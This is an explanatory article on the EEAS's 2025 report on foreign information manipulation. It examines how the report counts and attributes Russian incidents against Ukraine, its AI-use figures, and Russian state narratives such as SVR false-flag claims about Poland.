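# Russian AI-enabled information manipulation against Ukraine in the EEAS threat report on 2025

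## The EEAS report, the organisations involved and the terms they use

The European External Action Service (EEAS), the European Union's diplomatic service, has published a yearly report since 2023 on how foreign states manipulate public debate in other countries, typically with fake accounts, imitation news sites and forged documents. The fourth report came out on 17 March 2026 and covers 2025. The EEAS (2026) counted more incidents aimed at Ukraine than at any other country. It attributed more incidents worldwide to Russia than to any other state, and found that over a quarter of all incidents involved artificial intelligence. The Center for Countering Disinformation (CCD), a Ukrainian state body, passed the findings on to the Ukrainian public the same month.

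### The EEAS and the CCD

The EEAS has carried out the EU's common foreign and security policy since 2011. It began working on disinformation in 2015, starting with Ukraine. Russia had annexed Crimea in 2014 and was backing an armed conflict in the country's east. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2015) reported that some analysts saw the manipulation of information against Ukraine as part of a wider Russian "information warfare" against the West. Russia was also spending heavily on two outlets for foreign audiences, the broadcaster RT and the radio service Sputnik. At a summit on 19–20 March 2015, EU leaders asked for an action plan on strategic communication by June and for a team to work on it.

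That team, the East StratCom Task Force, started in September 2015. It explains EU policy in six eastern neighbours, including Ukraine, and collects examples of pro-Kremlin disinformation in a public database called EUvsDisinfo, according to the EEAS's *Questions and Answers about the East StratCom Task Force*. It still had only sixteen full-time staff in March 2021. The database held more than 11,000 cases that spring and more than 19,500 by the end of 2025, according to the EEAS (2026) activity report, issued in June 2026.

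The EEAS has an external mandate, and its page *The threat landscape* describes its work as focused on Russia and China in particular, so it is most likely to find operations by those two states. It is also a party to the dispute, as a diplomatic service with a policy to defend. Its task force that monitors Russian operations against Ukraine ran campaigns in 2025 to raise awareness of Ukraine's cause, and the EEAS helped to bring journalists from Africa and Brazil to the country to report on the war. These facts do not make its counts wrong, but they affect how to interpret them.

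The CCD is a working body of Ukraine's National Security and Defense Council. President Volodymyr Zelensky created it by a decree of 19 March 2021, eleven months before Russia's full-scale invasion. A second decree, which the Kyiv Post covered in *Zelensky approves regulation on center for countering disinformation* (2021), capped the staff at 52. It also put the Council's secretary in general charge of the centre's work and gave the president the power to appoint and dismiss its head.

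The centre monitors Russian operations and publishes constantly on Telegram, Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, Viber and YouTube, and through bloggers. *To overcome the enemy's lies* (2025), by the National Security and Defense Council of Ukraine, reports that the centre identified 21,335 "information threats" in its first four years. An "information threat" is the centre's own unit and can't be converted into the EEAS's incidents. The centre works with all of Ukraine's special services, cooperates with Meta, Google and TikTok, and exchanges information with 65 institutions, including NATO. Andriy Kovalenko led it from January 2024 and was in charge when the EEAS report appeared. He stepped down in September 2026, the news site Babel reported in *The head of the Center for Countering Disinformation Andriy Kovalenko is resigning*. The Council announced that Anait Khoperiia became acting head on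 1 October.

### From disinformation to FIMI

In its early years the task force used the word "disinformation" as an EU action plan defined it, to mean "verifiably false or misleading information" that somebody creates and spreads for money, or to deceive the public on purpose, and that may cause public harm. Honest mistakes, satire and openly partisan commentary fall outside this definition. An analyst who applies it has to show that each claim is false or misleading. The task force likewise described its work as concerned with the message and not the messenger.

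Much manipulation passes that test. Two hundred fake accounts can promote an accurate story about a corruption case until it seems to reflect national opinion, and a fact-checker will find nothing false in it. A hacker can steal genuine letters and leak them a week before a vote. The deception is about who is speaking, how many of them there are, or how the material became public.

In July 2021 the EEAS therefore proposed a different term, FIMI. Its two-page paper *Foreign Information Manipulation and Interference* (2021) defines FIMI as a pattern of mostly legal behaviour that threatens or could harm values, procedures and political processes. The behaviour has to be manipulative, intentional and coordinated. Those responsible may be states, other foreign actors, or proxies that a state secretly finances and controls. One person abroad who posts a false rumour in good faith is not engaged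 in FIMI, because there is neither intent nor coordination.

The paper lists false information as one sign of manipulation among several, along with fake accounts, fake websites, forged letters, online harassment and the censorship of critics. EU DisinfoLab (2023), a Brussels research group, summed up the change as a shift of focus from content to behaviour. In the same factsheet, the group notes that because this behaviour is "mostly non-illegal", governments can do little about it under existing law, which puts pressure on legislators to write new rules.

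The EEAS conceded in 2021 that intent is hard to establish. Analysts cannot observe it directly, so they infer it from conduct, especially from techniques that repeatedly appear together. The definition also fits poorly with channels that are open about who owns them. For example, Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service (SVR) issues press releases under its own name. The EEAS still treats them as part of Russian FIMI, citing the false or unsubstantiated claims in them and the networks that later amplify those claims. In practice, the EEAS therefore considers whether a claim is true, even though the definition does not require it to be false.

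### Incidents, observables, channels and manipulation sets

The EEAS uses the incident as its unit of counting. An incident is an action by one or more actors who pursue a particular objective and intend to deceive. It consists of observables and of tactics, techniques and procedures (TTPs), a term the field borrowed from the military and cybersecurity. An observable is a single recorded piece of content, such as a post, an article, an audio clip or a video. A tactic is a goal within the operation, a technique is an action that serves the goal, and a procedure is a particular combination of techniques, sometimes distinctive enough to identify an actor. A channel is the website or account that published or spread the content.

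An invented example shows how these fit together. An account on X posing as a German television station posts a video in which an AI imitation of a general's voice says that Germany has run out of ammunition because it gave too much to Ukraine. Within minutes, four more fake accounts post copies. The next morning, a website imitating a regional newspaper publishes an article about the general's supposed admission.

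This is one incident with six observables (the original post, the four copies and the article) and six channels (the five accounts and the website). Its TTPs include impersonating a broadcaster, cloning a voice and coordinating the posting of the copies. When accounts act together in this way and hide that they are doing so, the EEAS and the platforms call it coordinated inauthentic behaviour (CIB).

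If the same accounts post a second video a month later, with the same graphics and the same kind of synthetic voice but this time about the Polish army, that is a second incident. If the two incidents serve one objective, they may form a campaign. An analyst who recognises the accounts, graphics and habits will assign both incidents to one information manipulation set (IMS), a lasting collection of assets, tools and behaviours that presumably comes from a single actor. The EEAS shares this definition with VIGINUM, the French government agency that monitors foreign digital interference.

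An information manipulation set (IMS) is distinct from the actor behind it, who may be unknown. Investigators can therefore describe an operation in detail, follow it for years and warn others about it without first proving who is responsible. Some sets have several names because different teams found them independently. The one the EEAS calls Storm-1516 is also known as CopyCop and False Façade, and Operation Overload is also known as Matryoshka.

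Incidents vary in size. The 2025 totals average roughly 80 observables per incident, but a forged letter on a handful of Telegram channels counts the same as a video that hundreds of accounts push in six languages. A country's incident count therefore measures how often the EEAS saw operations directed at it, not how many people saw the content.

### The four classes of channel

The EEAS sorts channels by how closely they are tied to a government. State-official channels are overt channels that belong to the state, such as those of the Russian foreign ministry or the SVR. State-controlled channels are also overt, but they are media that a government runs, such as Sputnik and the news agencies TASS and RIA Novosti.

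The other two classes are covert. The EEAS considers state-linked channels to have an established connection to a state, and it puts War on Fakes, a Russian project that poses as a fact-checking service, in this class. State-aligned channels serve a state's aims and repeatedly appear alongside its known assets, but the EEAS has not established a connection and leaves them unattributed. "Russia-aligned" describes this unattributed activity and is a weaker claim than "attributed to Russia". The EEAS relies on the weaker claim for much of what it reports about Ukraine.

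The EEAS classified about 3,000 of the most active Russian and Chinese channels. Official channels made up 2.5%, state-controlled outlets 7%, state-linked channels 4.5% and state-aligned channels 86%. Sixteen pages later, the report puts the state-aligned share at 91%, with 7% of channels attributed to Russia and 2% to China. The two sets of figures would agree if the second grouped state-linked channels with the unattributed, state-aligned ones (86 plus 4.5 is 90.5), but the accompanying text counts state-linked channels as attributed. In both sets, around nine in ten of the most active channels conceal who runs them.

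### What the report contains

The EEAS detected 540 incidents in 2025, involving 10,500 channels and about 43,000 observables on 19 platforms. Ukraine was the most frequent target with 112 incidents, ahead of France with 107, Moldova with 94 and Germany with 71. The EEAS attributed 29% of all incidents to Russia and 6% to China. It did not attribute the remaining 65%, but noted signs of coordination with Russian or Chinese assets. AI-related techniques appeared in 147 incidents (27%), up from 41 the year before. These percentages all refer to incidents worldwide. The EEAS does not say how many of the 112 incidents against Ukraine used AI, or how many of those it attributed to Russia. It describes its data as a selective sample, so the figures are limited evidence about Russian activity as a whole.

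The first of the report's three parts contains these figures and short analyses of Russia, China, AI and elections. The third part maps the 3,000 or so core channels as a network, which the EEAS calls the "Galaxy". Each dot is a channel, sized by the number of incidents it took part in, and a line joins any two channels that appeared in the same incident. A line is evidence that two channels are associated, but it does not show that anyone directed both. A second version of the map marks out the individual manipulation sets. The third part also contains the only page devoted solely to Ukraine. The public can browse the networks on an online dashboard, the FIMI Explorer, which the EEAS intends to keep up to date, according to its report *Dismantling the Foreign Information Manipulation and Interference (FIMI) house of cards* (2026).

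The report's main proposal is a "Deterrence Playbook" that matches sanctions, law enforcement, platform regulation and public resilience to the stages of an operation, from its financing to the spread of its content. The EEAS considers it unrealistic to stop such operations altogether and instead wants to make them costly and unreliable enough that their sponsors reconsider.

Five groups of Russian or Russia-aligned channels recur in what the EEAS writes about Ukraine:

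- Russian state bodies and state media, whose claims anonymous Telegram channels back up with forged letters, maps and screenshots.
- Storm-1516, a set that plants staged videos on fabricated news sites and has contracted influencers to spread them.
- Operation Overload, which turns out imitation news videos, some with cloned voices.
- The operations of the Social Design Agency, a Russian company under EU sanctions. The best known is Doppelgänger, which copies the websites of real newspapers.
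- Portal Kombat, or the Pravda network, which publishes around 10,000 articles a day and may be feeding them to chatbots as well as to readers.

The EEAS calls Storm-1516 and Operation Overload Russia-aligned but does not attribute either to the Russian state. Ukrainian authorities also reported AI-generated videos that purport to show the war.

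## How the figures for Ukraine, Russia and AI were reached

Before an incident can appear in the EEAS's statistics, an analyst has to find it, decide where it begins and ends, and record which countries it targets and which techniques it uses. Naming the state behind it is a separate decision that needs its own evidence. The EEAS has changed several of these steps since its first report, so a change in the figures between 2022 and 2025 may be due to Russian behaviour or to the EEAS's methods, and the published data often aren't enough to tell which.

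### What the EEAS looks for

The EEAS relies on open-source analysis, using publicly available material such as posts, articles and website registration details. It does not cover all regions or languages. The incidents in its fourth report are ones that public reporting or independent analysis had associated with foreign manipulation, so operations that had already been exposed were probably more likely to be included. The EEAS describes the result as "a selective, time-bound sample of observed activity" and warns that its findings "do not claim to be exhaustive or representative of overall FIMI activity".

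Analysts also search where they expect to find manipulation. In its second report, which covers 2023, the EEAS (2024) said its method had made detection "more targeted" because analysts could look for techniques they considered high-risk. This is a sensible way to catch known operations, but it affects the statistics. Analysts who look for imitation news videos on X because an operation used them last year will find more of them than a random sample would contain.

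The monitoring itself was changing during 2025. That year the EEAS launched a "FIMI Situational Awareness Hub" and expanded its monitoring and early warning.

The EEAS is not always as careful in the fourth report as in its disclaimer. It writes that attacks increased in frequency and intensity, but that claim requires a sample drawn in the same way each year, and analysts did not draw it that way. The EEAS also calls the report "the most comprehensive mapping of FIMI activities in 2025", which may well be true even though the sample is selective.

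### How an incident becomes a database record

The EEAS encodes every incident in STIX (Structured Threat Information Expression), a data format that cybersecurity analysts use to exchange descriptions of attacks. A STIX record consists of objects, which can represent actors, techniques or countries, and the relationships between them, such as an actor using a technique or targeting a country.

Suppose an anonymous Telegram channel posts a forged letter in which a Ukrainian minister promises Polish generals part of western Ukraine, and a French-language website then publishes an article about it. The analyst records the post and the article as observables and links the incident to the two channels, to techniques such as forging a document, and to the countries it targets. Ukraine is clearly a target. Poland could be one too, as could France, whose public is reading the article. If nobody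 knows who runs the channels, the record has no link to an actor.

The format lets organisations combine their findings without retyping them. According to the EEAS, the EU and the United States agreed in 2023 on a shared standard for exchanging such data. The format should also let the EEAS count, with a simple query, the incidents linked to both Ukraine and an AI technique, but the EEAS has not published that number.

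STIX does not specify how much activity counts as one incident. The EEAS's first report (2023) recorded 993 observables across 100 incidents from late 2022, or about ten per incident. The median incident lasted 37 hours from the first post to the last significant push, and the largest had 51 observables, not counting retweets. By 2025 the average had risen to about 80 observables per incident. The EEAS does not explain the increase, which could come from larger networks of fake accounts or from a decision to start counting reshared posts. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, has named inconsistent data as a main obstacle to studying information manipulation and cyberattacks together. It notes that open-source records often cover an entire operation containing several incidents. The same activity may therefore be counted once or several times, depending on who records it.

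EEAS analysts classify techniques using DISARM (Disinformation Analysis and Risk Management), an open-source catalogue that numbers and defines each one. In the 2022 sample they recorded 308 uses of 72 different techniques, about three per incident. Two thirds of these were for preparing an operation, 20% for executing it and 13% for planning it. The most frequent techniques were making images and making videos, and the most frequent means of delivery was diplomatic accounts.

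Some DISARM labels describe things an analyst can see, such as the making of a video, but others require a judgement about purpose. These include dismissing criticism (T0075), distorting the facts (T0076) and dividing a society (T0079). In 2023 the EEAS called such aims "presumed objectives". It judged then that 42% of Russian incidents were meant to distract, by shifting attention or blame to somebody else, and 35% to distort. In the 2025 data it found that Russia mostly distorted and divided. Russia may have changed its approach, but two analysts can easily disagree about whether a video blaming Ukraine for high energy prices distracts, distorts or divides, and the fourth report gives no measure of how often they do.

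### How the EEAS attributes an incident

A chart in the fourth report appears to show 540 incidents: 157 for Russia, 31 for China, 4 for both and 348 unattributed. The 4 are presumably the rare cases the EEAS reports of Russian and Chinese infrastructure working in unison. Russia's share is 29.1% and China's is 5.7%, matching the published 29% and 6%. The unattributed share is 64.4%, slightly under the published 65%, which is what remains after subtracting 29% and 6% from 100%.

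The EEAS starts attribution with the channels. To attribute a covert channel, it needs evidence of a connection to a state, and its clearest worked example is Chinese. About twelve apparently independent websites, which researchers call Falsos Amigos, were using AI to rewrite and translate articles from the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN. Anyone could have copied the articles, so the stronger evidence was that the websites shared a central node on a domain registered by a Chinese state-owned media company.

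The EEAS is similarly confident about Doppelgänger, and names two companies, the Social Design Agency and Struktura, as its operators. It has not named an operator for Operation Overload or Storm-1516, although their accounts keep appearing in the same incidents as Russian channels.

The EEAS is less clear about how it uses its classification of channels to attribute incidents. Many incidents involve both attributed and unattributed channels. In late 2022, for instance, unattributed channels published most of a series of imitations, including fake covers of European satirical magazines that mocked Zelensky, and Russian state-controlled or state-linked outlets quickly picked them up. For its sample from that period, the EEAS counted an incident only if attributed channels played a significant part in starting, relaying or amplifying it. The fourth report classifies channels with a scheme from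 the third report, but contains no rule for how large a part an attributed channel must play before an incident counts as Russian. A reader therefore can't tell whether the EEAS would count an incident as Russian if an anonymous channel forged a letter and the news agency TASS reported on it.

The change greatly affects any comparison between years. In 2022, Russian channels took part in 88 of the 100 incidents and Chinese channels in 17, with five incidents involving both. All 100 had an attributed channel because the earlier rule excluded incidents without one. The Russian share fell to 29% in 2025 because the EEAS now includes incidents it can't attribute to anyone, not because Russian activity collapsed.

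For the same reason, 29% is a minimum. Russia would have had a part in 161 of the 540 incidents (30%) if none of the unattributed ones were Russian, and in 509 (94%) if all of them were. The true figure for the sample is somewhere in that range but below 94%, because the EEAS links some of the unattributed activity to China.

### What the count of 112 measures

Ukraine was a target in 112 of 540 incidents, or 20.7%. France was a target in 19.8%, Moldova in 17.4% and Germany in 13.1%. An incident can evidently count for several countries, because the counts for the fifteen countries that the EEAS lists add up to 599, which is 59 more than the number of incidents. The EEAS also reports that more than 100 countries were targets, so at least 86 others must have had at least one incident each, which brings the sum to 685 or more. Many of the incidents against Ukraine may therefore also be in the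 French or German count.

Ukraine's lead over France is only five incidents. A handful of different decisions about cases like the forged letter would have put France first.

The count also leaves out incidents that concern the war without targeting Ukraine. In the 2022 sample, the EEAS recorded 33 incidents against Ukraine and its representatives, but judged that 60 were mainly meant to support the invasion. For example, a video claiming that the German chancellor is ruining Germans with aid to Kyiv could be counted only under Germany. The count of 112 therefore probably understates how much of the 2025 activity served Russia's war, and the fourth report does not give the number of incidents mainly meant to support it.

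The totals don't show how many of the 112 incidents against Ukraine used AI. AI appeared in 147 incidents and was absent from 393. Both groups are larger than 112, so the number of incidents against Ukraine that used AI could be anything from 0 to 112. Russia had a part in 161 attributed incidents, which leaves 379 others, so the number of incidents against Ukraine attributed at least partly to Russia could also be anything from 0 to 112.

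The estimate of about 30 incidents with AI, which is 27% of 112, is no better than a guess because it assumes AI was as common in operations against Ukraine as everywhere else. The EEAS's page about Ukraine describes press releases, staged videos, forged letters, inauthentic maps and poorly edited screenshots but does not mention AI, which could mean the true number is lower. It could also be higher, since the report elsewhere describes cloned voices in the videos of Operation Overload and Storm-1516, both of which targeted Ukraine. The number is unlikely to be as low as 0 or as high as 112.

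### Whether AI use really more than tripled

The EEAS counted 41 incidents with AI in 2024 and 147 in 2025. The difference of 106 is 259% of 41, hence the published increase of 259%. Put another way, there were 3.6 times as many. The EEAS does not divide the 147 between Russia and China. (The Foreign Intelligence Service of Ukraine, in *russia and China Stepping up Hybrid Pressure on the EU's Information Space* (2026), mistakenly reported AI in all 540.)

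Earlier numbers were much lower. In the 2022 sample, the EEAS mentions an animated video with an AI-generated voice. It listed supposed disadvantages of Ukraine joining NATO and was falsely presented as the work of an EU defence college. In 2023, the EEAS found AI-generated media in fewer than 20 of 750 incidents, or under 3%. One was an altered video from November 2023 that urged Ukrainians to launch a coup. The EEAS concluded at the time that AI was "an evolution rather than a revolution", since recycled photos, memes and edited clips already cost little to make.

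The increase from under 3% to 27% in two years is hard to attribute to labelling alone. AI tools became better and cheaper over the same period, and the EEAS can point to particular changes in behaviour, such as the switch from generic synthetic voices to imitations of real people. Another cause is that Operation Overload and Storm-1516, which both use AI, greatly increased their output in 2025. If an operation makes twice as many videos and uses AI in the same proportion of them, the number of AI incidents can rise without any change in technique.

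The exact size of the increase is less reliable. The EEAS does not list the techniques it counts as AI-related. Its examples range from cloned voices to AI-made logos for fake websites, and its wording suggests that one such technique is enough to include an incident among the 147. Some cases are unclear. Paperwall, a Chinese network of imitation news sites, republishes machine-translated articles within hours, and the EEAS found signs of automation but no clear evidence of a large language model. An analyst with a lower threshold would count it. If analysts paid more attention to AI in 2025 than in 2024, which would be natural given how much people were talking about it, part of the increase comes from that closer attention.

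Analysts also miss some uses of AI. They recognised it on the Falsos Amigos websites by error messages and prompts that the operators had forgotten to delete, and by prompts left in the names of image files. More careful operators would have left no such traces, and AI-written text in particular can be impossible to distinguish from text written by people. The count of 147 could therefore be too low, even if the 259% figure exaggerates the change.

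### Whether Russia paid less attention to Ukraine

The number of incidents against Ukraine was lower in 2025 than in 2023, but so was the total.

| | EEAS, first report | EEAS, second report | EEAS, fourth report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | 1 October to 5 December 2022 | 1 December 2022 to 30 November 2023 | 1 January to 31 December 2025 |
| Incidents | 100 | 750 | 540 |
| Incidents against Ukraine | 33 | 160 | 112 |
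| Share of all incidents | 33% | 21% | 21% |
| Incidents against Ukraine per month | about 15 | about 13 | about 9 |

The third report, from March 2025, is missing from the table. The figures usually quoted from it are 505 incidents, 257 of them against Ukraine. On those figures, Ukraine's share rose from 21% to 51% and then fell back to 21% a year later. Russian interest in Ukraine is unlikely to have more than doubled and then halved in the middle of the war, and the EEAS doesn't suggest that it did. It writes that the war and Ukraine's international partners remained Russia's central priorities in 2025.

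There is some evidence of a real shift. Moldova held a parliamentary election in 2025 and Armenia was due to hold one in June 2026. According to the EEAS, nearly half of Operation Overload's imitation videos in 2025 were about these two countries, and the share aimed at Ukraine, France and Germany fell. The operation can make only a limited number of videos a day, so targeting some countries leaves less capacity for others. But this evidence covers only one operation, and the EEAS gives no similar comparison with earlier years for the Russian state channels that also target Ukraine.

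The counting also seems to have changed. In 2023 the EEAS recorded 750 incidents and 480 cases of an incident targeting a country, or about 0.6 countries per incident. Half of the incidents targeted no country, only organisations, individuals or nobody in particular. In 2025 the average was at least 1.3 countries per incident. Ukraine's share of all country targets fell from a third in 2023 to at most 16% in 2025, although its share of incidents was the same in both years. Operations probably spread to many more countries, and analysts probably also began to record more countries for each incident.

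The EEAS wrote in 2024 that its number of cases had almost doubled, and attributed this largely to a common framework it had introduced, which helped analysts find more. The share of incidents connected with a particular event, such as an election or a summit, rose from about 21% in 2023 to nearly half in 2025. Some of this increase may also come from how analysts recorded events, since 2023 was the first year they did so systematically.

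If the usual figures for the third report are right, the fall from 257 to 112 is therefore weak evidence that Russia turned away from Ukraine. The ranking is somewhat more reliable, because Ukraine came first in both 2023 and 2025 despite different rules and totals, although only narrowly in 2025.

The fourth report also contains small errors, which are a reason for caution about small differences between its figures. It gives two figures for the share of state-aligned channels, 86% and 91%, and calls Moldova's 2025 vote parliamentary in one chapter and presidential in another. It also dates the vote to October, though Moldovans voted on 28 September. None of these errors changes a headline figure, but they suggest hurried editing.

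### Why 88% of the content came from X

About 88% of the observables in the 2025 data, roughly 38,000 of 43,000, were on X. The rest were spread across 18 other platforms. The EEAS says this is because networks of coordinated fake accounts are active on X and such accounts are easy to create there. It adds that researchers can get data from X more easily than from most other large platforms, which restrict access.

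The published figures don't show how much of X's 88% share reflects where operations took place and how much reflects where analysts could look. Counting observables also raises X's share, because a network that posts the same video from 200 accounts produces 200 observables, while a Telegram channel that posts it once to 200,000 subscribers produces one. For the 2023 incidents, the EEAS reported how often channels on each platform took part, and Telegram came first with 496 uses and X second with 452. Because that measure differs from a count of posts, comparing the two years' figures doesn't show that operations moved to X.

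This gap in monitoring matters a good deal for Ukraine. The EEAS notes that many incidents targeting Ukraine and Eastern Europe are on Telegram, one of the most popular messaging services there. Operation Overload, for example, posts videos aimed at Western Europe mainly on X and those aimed at Eastern Europe mainly on Telegram. Monitoring that covers X best will therefore be better at finding attempts to turn Germans or French people against Ukraine than attempts to demoralise Ukrainians. The EEAS probably also misses some operations against African countries, which often use Facebook groups and pages.

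The EEAS data could be missing a lot of activity. They contain 10,500 channels for all of 2025, across all platforms and countries. The EEAS reports that TikTok alone disrupted more than 13,000 inauthentic accounts that were active around the Moldovan election.

### Objections to counting incidents

Some of the objections come from people in the field. At a June 2022 workshop held by the Carnegie Endowment's project on influence operations, experts from governments, companies and civil society agreed on what they needed but found that they had no common definitions or analytical standards. The EEAS reported this and presented its framework as a remedy. The framework has helped several organisations describe operations in the same terms, but a shared format cannot make two samples comparable if their collectors looked in different places.

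Compossible's *The Shadow FIMI OSINT Report*, which a blogger published on the same day as the fourth report, raises a sharper objection by applying the EEAS's methods to people the EEAS leaves out, chiefly Elon Musk, the owner of X. The blogger writes that Musk directly intervened in elections in Germany, Britain and Poland, and calls the omission a political choice. The EEAS had already said in 2023 that its mandate and current priorities limited it to Russia and China, and that anybody may apply its methods to other actors, foreign or domestic. This is a fair defence, but that limited scope means the data can't show how large Russia's part is in the manipulation of public debate as a whole. The blogger also wrongly treats the 88% as X's share of all the activity the EEAS detected. It is X's share of recorded posts, which depends partly on access to data.

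The ratio of 29% to 6% says little about whether Russia or China tries harder, because the figures can miss some Chinese activity. China Observers' *Europe's Awakening to the FIMI Challenge* sees growing awareness in the fourth report that Chinese activity needs separate analysis, partly because China puts much effort into silencing people by threatening critics abroad or their families. The EEAS considers this hard to track. A journalist who decides not to publish an article, for example, leaves no observable.

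The EEAS accepted in 2024 that many individual incidents have limited impact, but argued that constant manipulation can wear away trust in democracy over the long term. This may be true, but a count of incidents can't confirm it, because the count would be the same whether or not trust was falling. The EEAS also suggested in 2024 that operators might add AI to an otherwise obscure attack to attract news coverage and make the threat look larger than it is, and publishing an increase of 259% gives them some of that coverage.

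## Russian state channels and Telegram: the stories told about Ukraine

Russian ministries, intelligence services and state media carry out much of the activity against Ukraine under their own names. The EEAS found three aims in the 2025 content about Ukraine. The first is to reduce foreign support by claiming that aid to Kyiv is a waste and that EU leaders profit from the war and want to prolong it. The second is to portray Ukraine as the instigator of attacks, usually by accusing it of "false flag" operations, which are attacks staged to look like the other side's work. The third is to portray Ukrainians abroad, especially refugees, as terrorists and other criminals, as Russian and Russia-aligned channels did during the Polish presidential and German parliamentary elections of 2025.

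The false-flag claims tend to follow breaking news. In 2025 they came after a drone hit the radiation shield at Chernobyl, after Russian drones entered Poland in September and after saboteurs damaged a Polish railway in November. Investigators rarely know who was responsible in the first hours, so there are few other explanations to compete with a confident accusation.

### What Ukrainians, Europeans and Africans hear

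Ukrainians mostly encounter this content in Russian. According to the EEAS, it is meant to make them tired of the war, undermine the military and weaken their trust in EU support. It also justifies the invasion to readers in Russia.

*Beyond the Battlefield* (2026), by the EEAS and the Center for Countering Disinformation, goes into more detail. It is a joint report on Russian attempts to obstruct Ukraine's accession to the EU, and the CCD wrote the part about Ukrainian audiences. The centre sorted the stories into four groups:

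- The EU prolongs the war to weaken Russia. In this version the EU is responsible for Ukrainian deaths, and the Russian invasion drops out of the explanation.
- EU countries want to divide Ukraine among themselves. Examples include an invented Franco-British partition plan and "Operation Turul", a supposed Hungarian plan to seize Transcarpathia.
- Integration with the EU is a cover for foreign control. One campaign attacked a draft law on taxing digital platforms, and the CCD cites it as an example of how channels present ordinary regulation as coercion by Brussels.
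- Ukraine is incompatible with EU values. Channels exaggerate real problems with corruption and reform, and quote European officials out of context.

These stories contradict one another. If Brussels is determined to control Ukraine, it has little reason to keep the country out. The CCD considers the contradictions deliberate and meant to overload people until they distrust every version of events. That may be true, but many separate channels, each posting whatever upsets its readers, would also contradict one another without any planning.

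The EEAS wrote the joint report's section on EU audiences, which groups content by what it attacks: values, people and their leaders, or money. Attacks on values are meant to weaken social cohesion. Attacks on people and leaders depict Ukrainian officials as corrupt and ordinary Ukrainians as dangerous. Content about money claims that Ukrainian leaders steal aid, that the aid makes EU taxpayers poorer, and that supporting Kyiv could draw EU countries into the war.

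The emphasis differs by country. Content for German readers blames Ukraine for their financial hardship. Content for French readers is more conspiratorial and often involves President Emmanuel Macron or arms trafficking. Content for Polish readers is mostly about refugees and the massacres of Poles by Ukrainian nationalists in Volhynia and Eastern Galicia during the Second World War.

Another claim in Poland is that Ukrainians live at the country's expense. DFRLab's *How social media manipulation fuels anti-Ukraine sentiment in Poland* (2025) cites a Polish state bank's finding that Ukrainians paid 15.2 billion złoty into the state budget in 2024 and received 2.8 billion from the child benefit programme Family 800+. These figures leave out other public spending, such as schools and health care, but they are still hard to reconcile with the claim that refugees only take from the state.

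In the stories aimed at African audiences, Ukraine helps terrorist and criminal groups in Africa, particularly south of the Sahara, while Russia brings stability, and EU countries are accomplices because they support Kyiv. TASS and RIA Novosti quote Russian and African officials and supposed experts, including representatives of the Russian mercenary organisation Wagner. Sputnik Africa, RT's French service and local sites of the Portal Kombat network then publish the material in French and English. Unattributed accounts on Facebook and X add so-called investigations and leaked documents. The EEAS gives no audience figures for these stories.

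The joint report concludes that a growing share of Russian resources goes to EU and international audiences. It suggests this is because Ukrainians consistently support joining the EU, so opinion in the member states is easier to change and matters more for the outcome. The reasoning is plausible, but neither of the two bodies behind the report has measured Russian spending, and the conclusion rests on the content their analysts found.

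### How an SVR statement becomes local news

The joint report describes a common three-step route for spreading a story. The SVR, Russia's foreign intelligence service, publishes a press release citing anonymous sources in the secret services. State media such as TASS, RIA Novosti and Sputnik report it. Covert channels then translate the story into EU languages and adapt it to local concerns.

An intelligence service has an excuse for not revealing its sources. The news agency that quotes the service and the local site that quotes the agency can both say that they are only passing on, accurately, what somebody else said. Readers at the end of the chain see a claim attributed to a named institution, but they can't check it.

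Ukraine Crisis Media Center's *The Service of Foreign Propaganda* identifies five operations in 2025 in which the SVR played an active part. It finds that the SVR's statements named no individuals, gave no exact dates and presented no evidence, relying instead on phrases such as "according to available data". The SVR claimed that Ukraine was planning attacks on Russian embassies in EU countries, a provocation at the Russian-occupied Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant and the sabotage of a foreign ship in a European port. It also claimed that NATO was preparing to put military pressure on Transnistria, a separatist region of Moldova, and that France was about to send fighters to Ukraine disguised as private contractors.

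Interfax-Ukraine's *Russian special services spreading fake about France's alleged plans to involve PMCs* (2025) notes that the SVR cited a real French government decree to support the claim about France. According to the Ukraine Crisis Media Center, the French rules concerned private military companies in general, and Paris had not decided to send troops.

The SVR also reuses its storylines. Meduza's *Moscow claims Ukrainian intelligence services are planning false flag attacks* (2025) covered an 11 February statement claiming that Ukraine planned to blow up a foreign vessel in the Baltic Sea with Russian-made naval mines, so that NATO would close the sea to Russia. The later story about a ship in a European port is much the same.

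### From a warning about Poland to the railway sabotage

On 10 September 2025, Poland shot down Russian drones that had entered its airspace during a mass strike on Ukraine. The Polish research institute PISM found that X accounts with a large reach, known for spreading Russian disinformation, began warning of a Ukrainian provocation before the drones arrived. DFRLab found that the accusation recurred afterwards, with claims that Ukraine was trying to drag Poland and NATO into the war.

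The SVR built on this on 30 September. TASS's *Kiev regime plotting highly publicized provocation in Poland, SVR says* described the drones as an earlier Ukrainian provocation and said another was planned. Fighters from two units of Russians and Belarusians fighting for Ukraine would supposedly enter Poland disguised as Russian and Belarusian special forces. Polish services would "neutralize" them, and they would then tell journalists that Moscow and Minsk had sent them. The plan might also include simulated attacks on critical infrastructure. Polish intelligence was supposedly helping to organise this plot against its own country. The article contains no response from Kyiv or Warsaw.

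Other outlets repeated the story the same day. At 15:11 the Bulgarian site Fakti published *SVR accuses Kiev of preparing a provocation against Russia and Belarus* (2025), citing News.bg, which cited TASS, which cited the press release. The Italian news agency ANSA also relied on TASS, but its *Ukraine preparing sensational provocation in Poland* added potential drone strikes, which TASS's English article does not mention as part of the new plot. yourNEWS's *Russia Alleges Ukraine Preparing False Flag Operation in Poland* (2025) took the story from RT, and the blog Prophecy Update reposted it. Cuba's Radio Rebelde went further than most in *Ukraine Plans a High-Profile Provocation in Europe*, which attributes parts of the story to the SVR but states as fact that Ukrainian and Polish intelligence devised the plan.

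An apparent copy of Sputnik's article *Ukraine preparing new high profile provocation* (2025) appeared on a privately run domain. The joint report names such mirror sites as one way content from sanctioned Russian media still reaches readers in the EU. But nothing suggests that ANSA belongs to a Russian operation. It accurately reported that the SVR had made an accusation, and the method works partly because news agencies routinely report such accusations.

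The CCD responded within hours. In Kyiv Independent's *'Classic false-flag operation'* (2025), the centre's deputy head, Alina Alieksieieva, called the claim an "information alibi" for possible future actions by Russia itself. The Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, judged the same day that Russia and Belarus might be preparing sabotage in Poland that they would blame on Ukraine, according to NV's *Russia, Belarus eye provocation against Poland under false flag* (2025).

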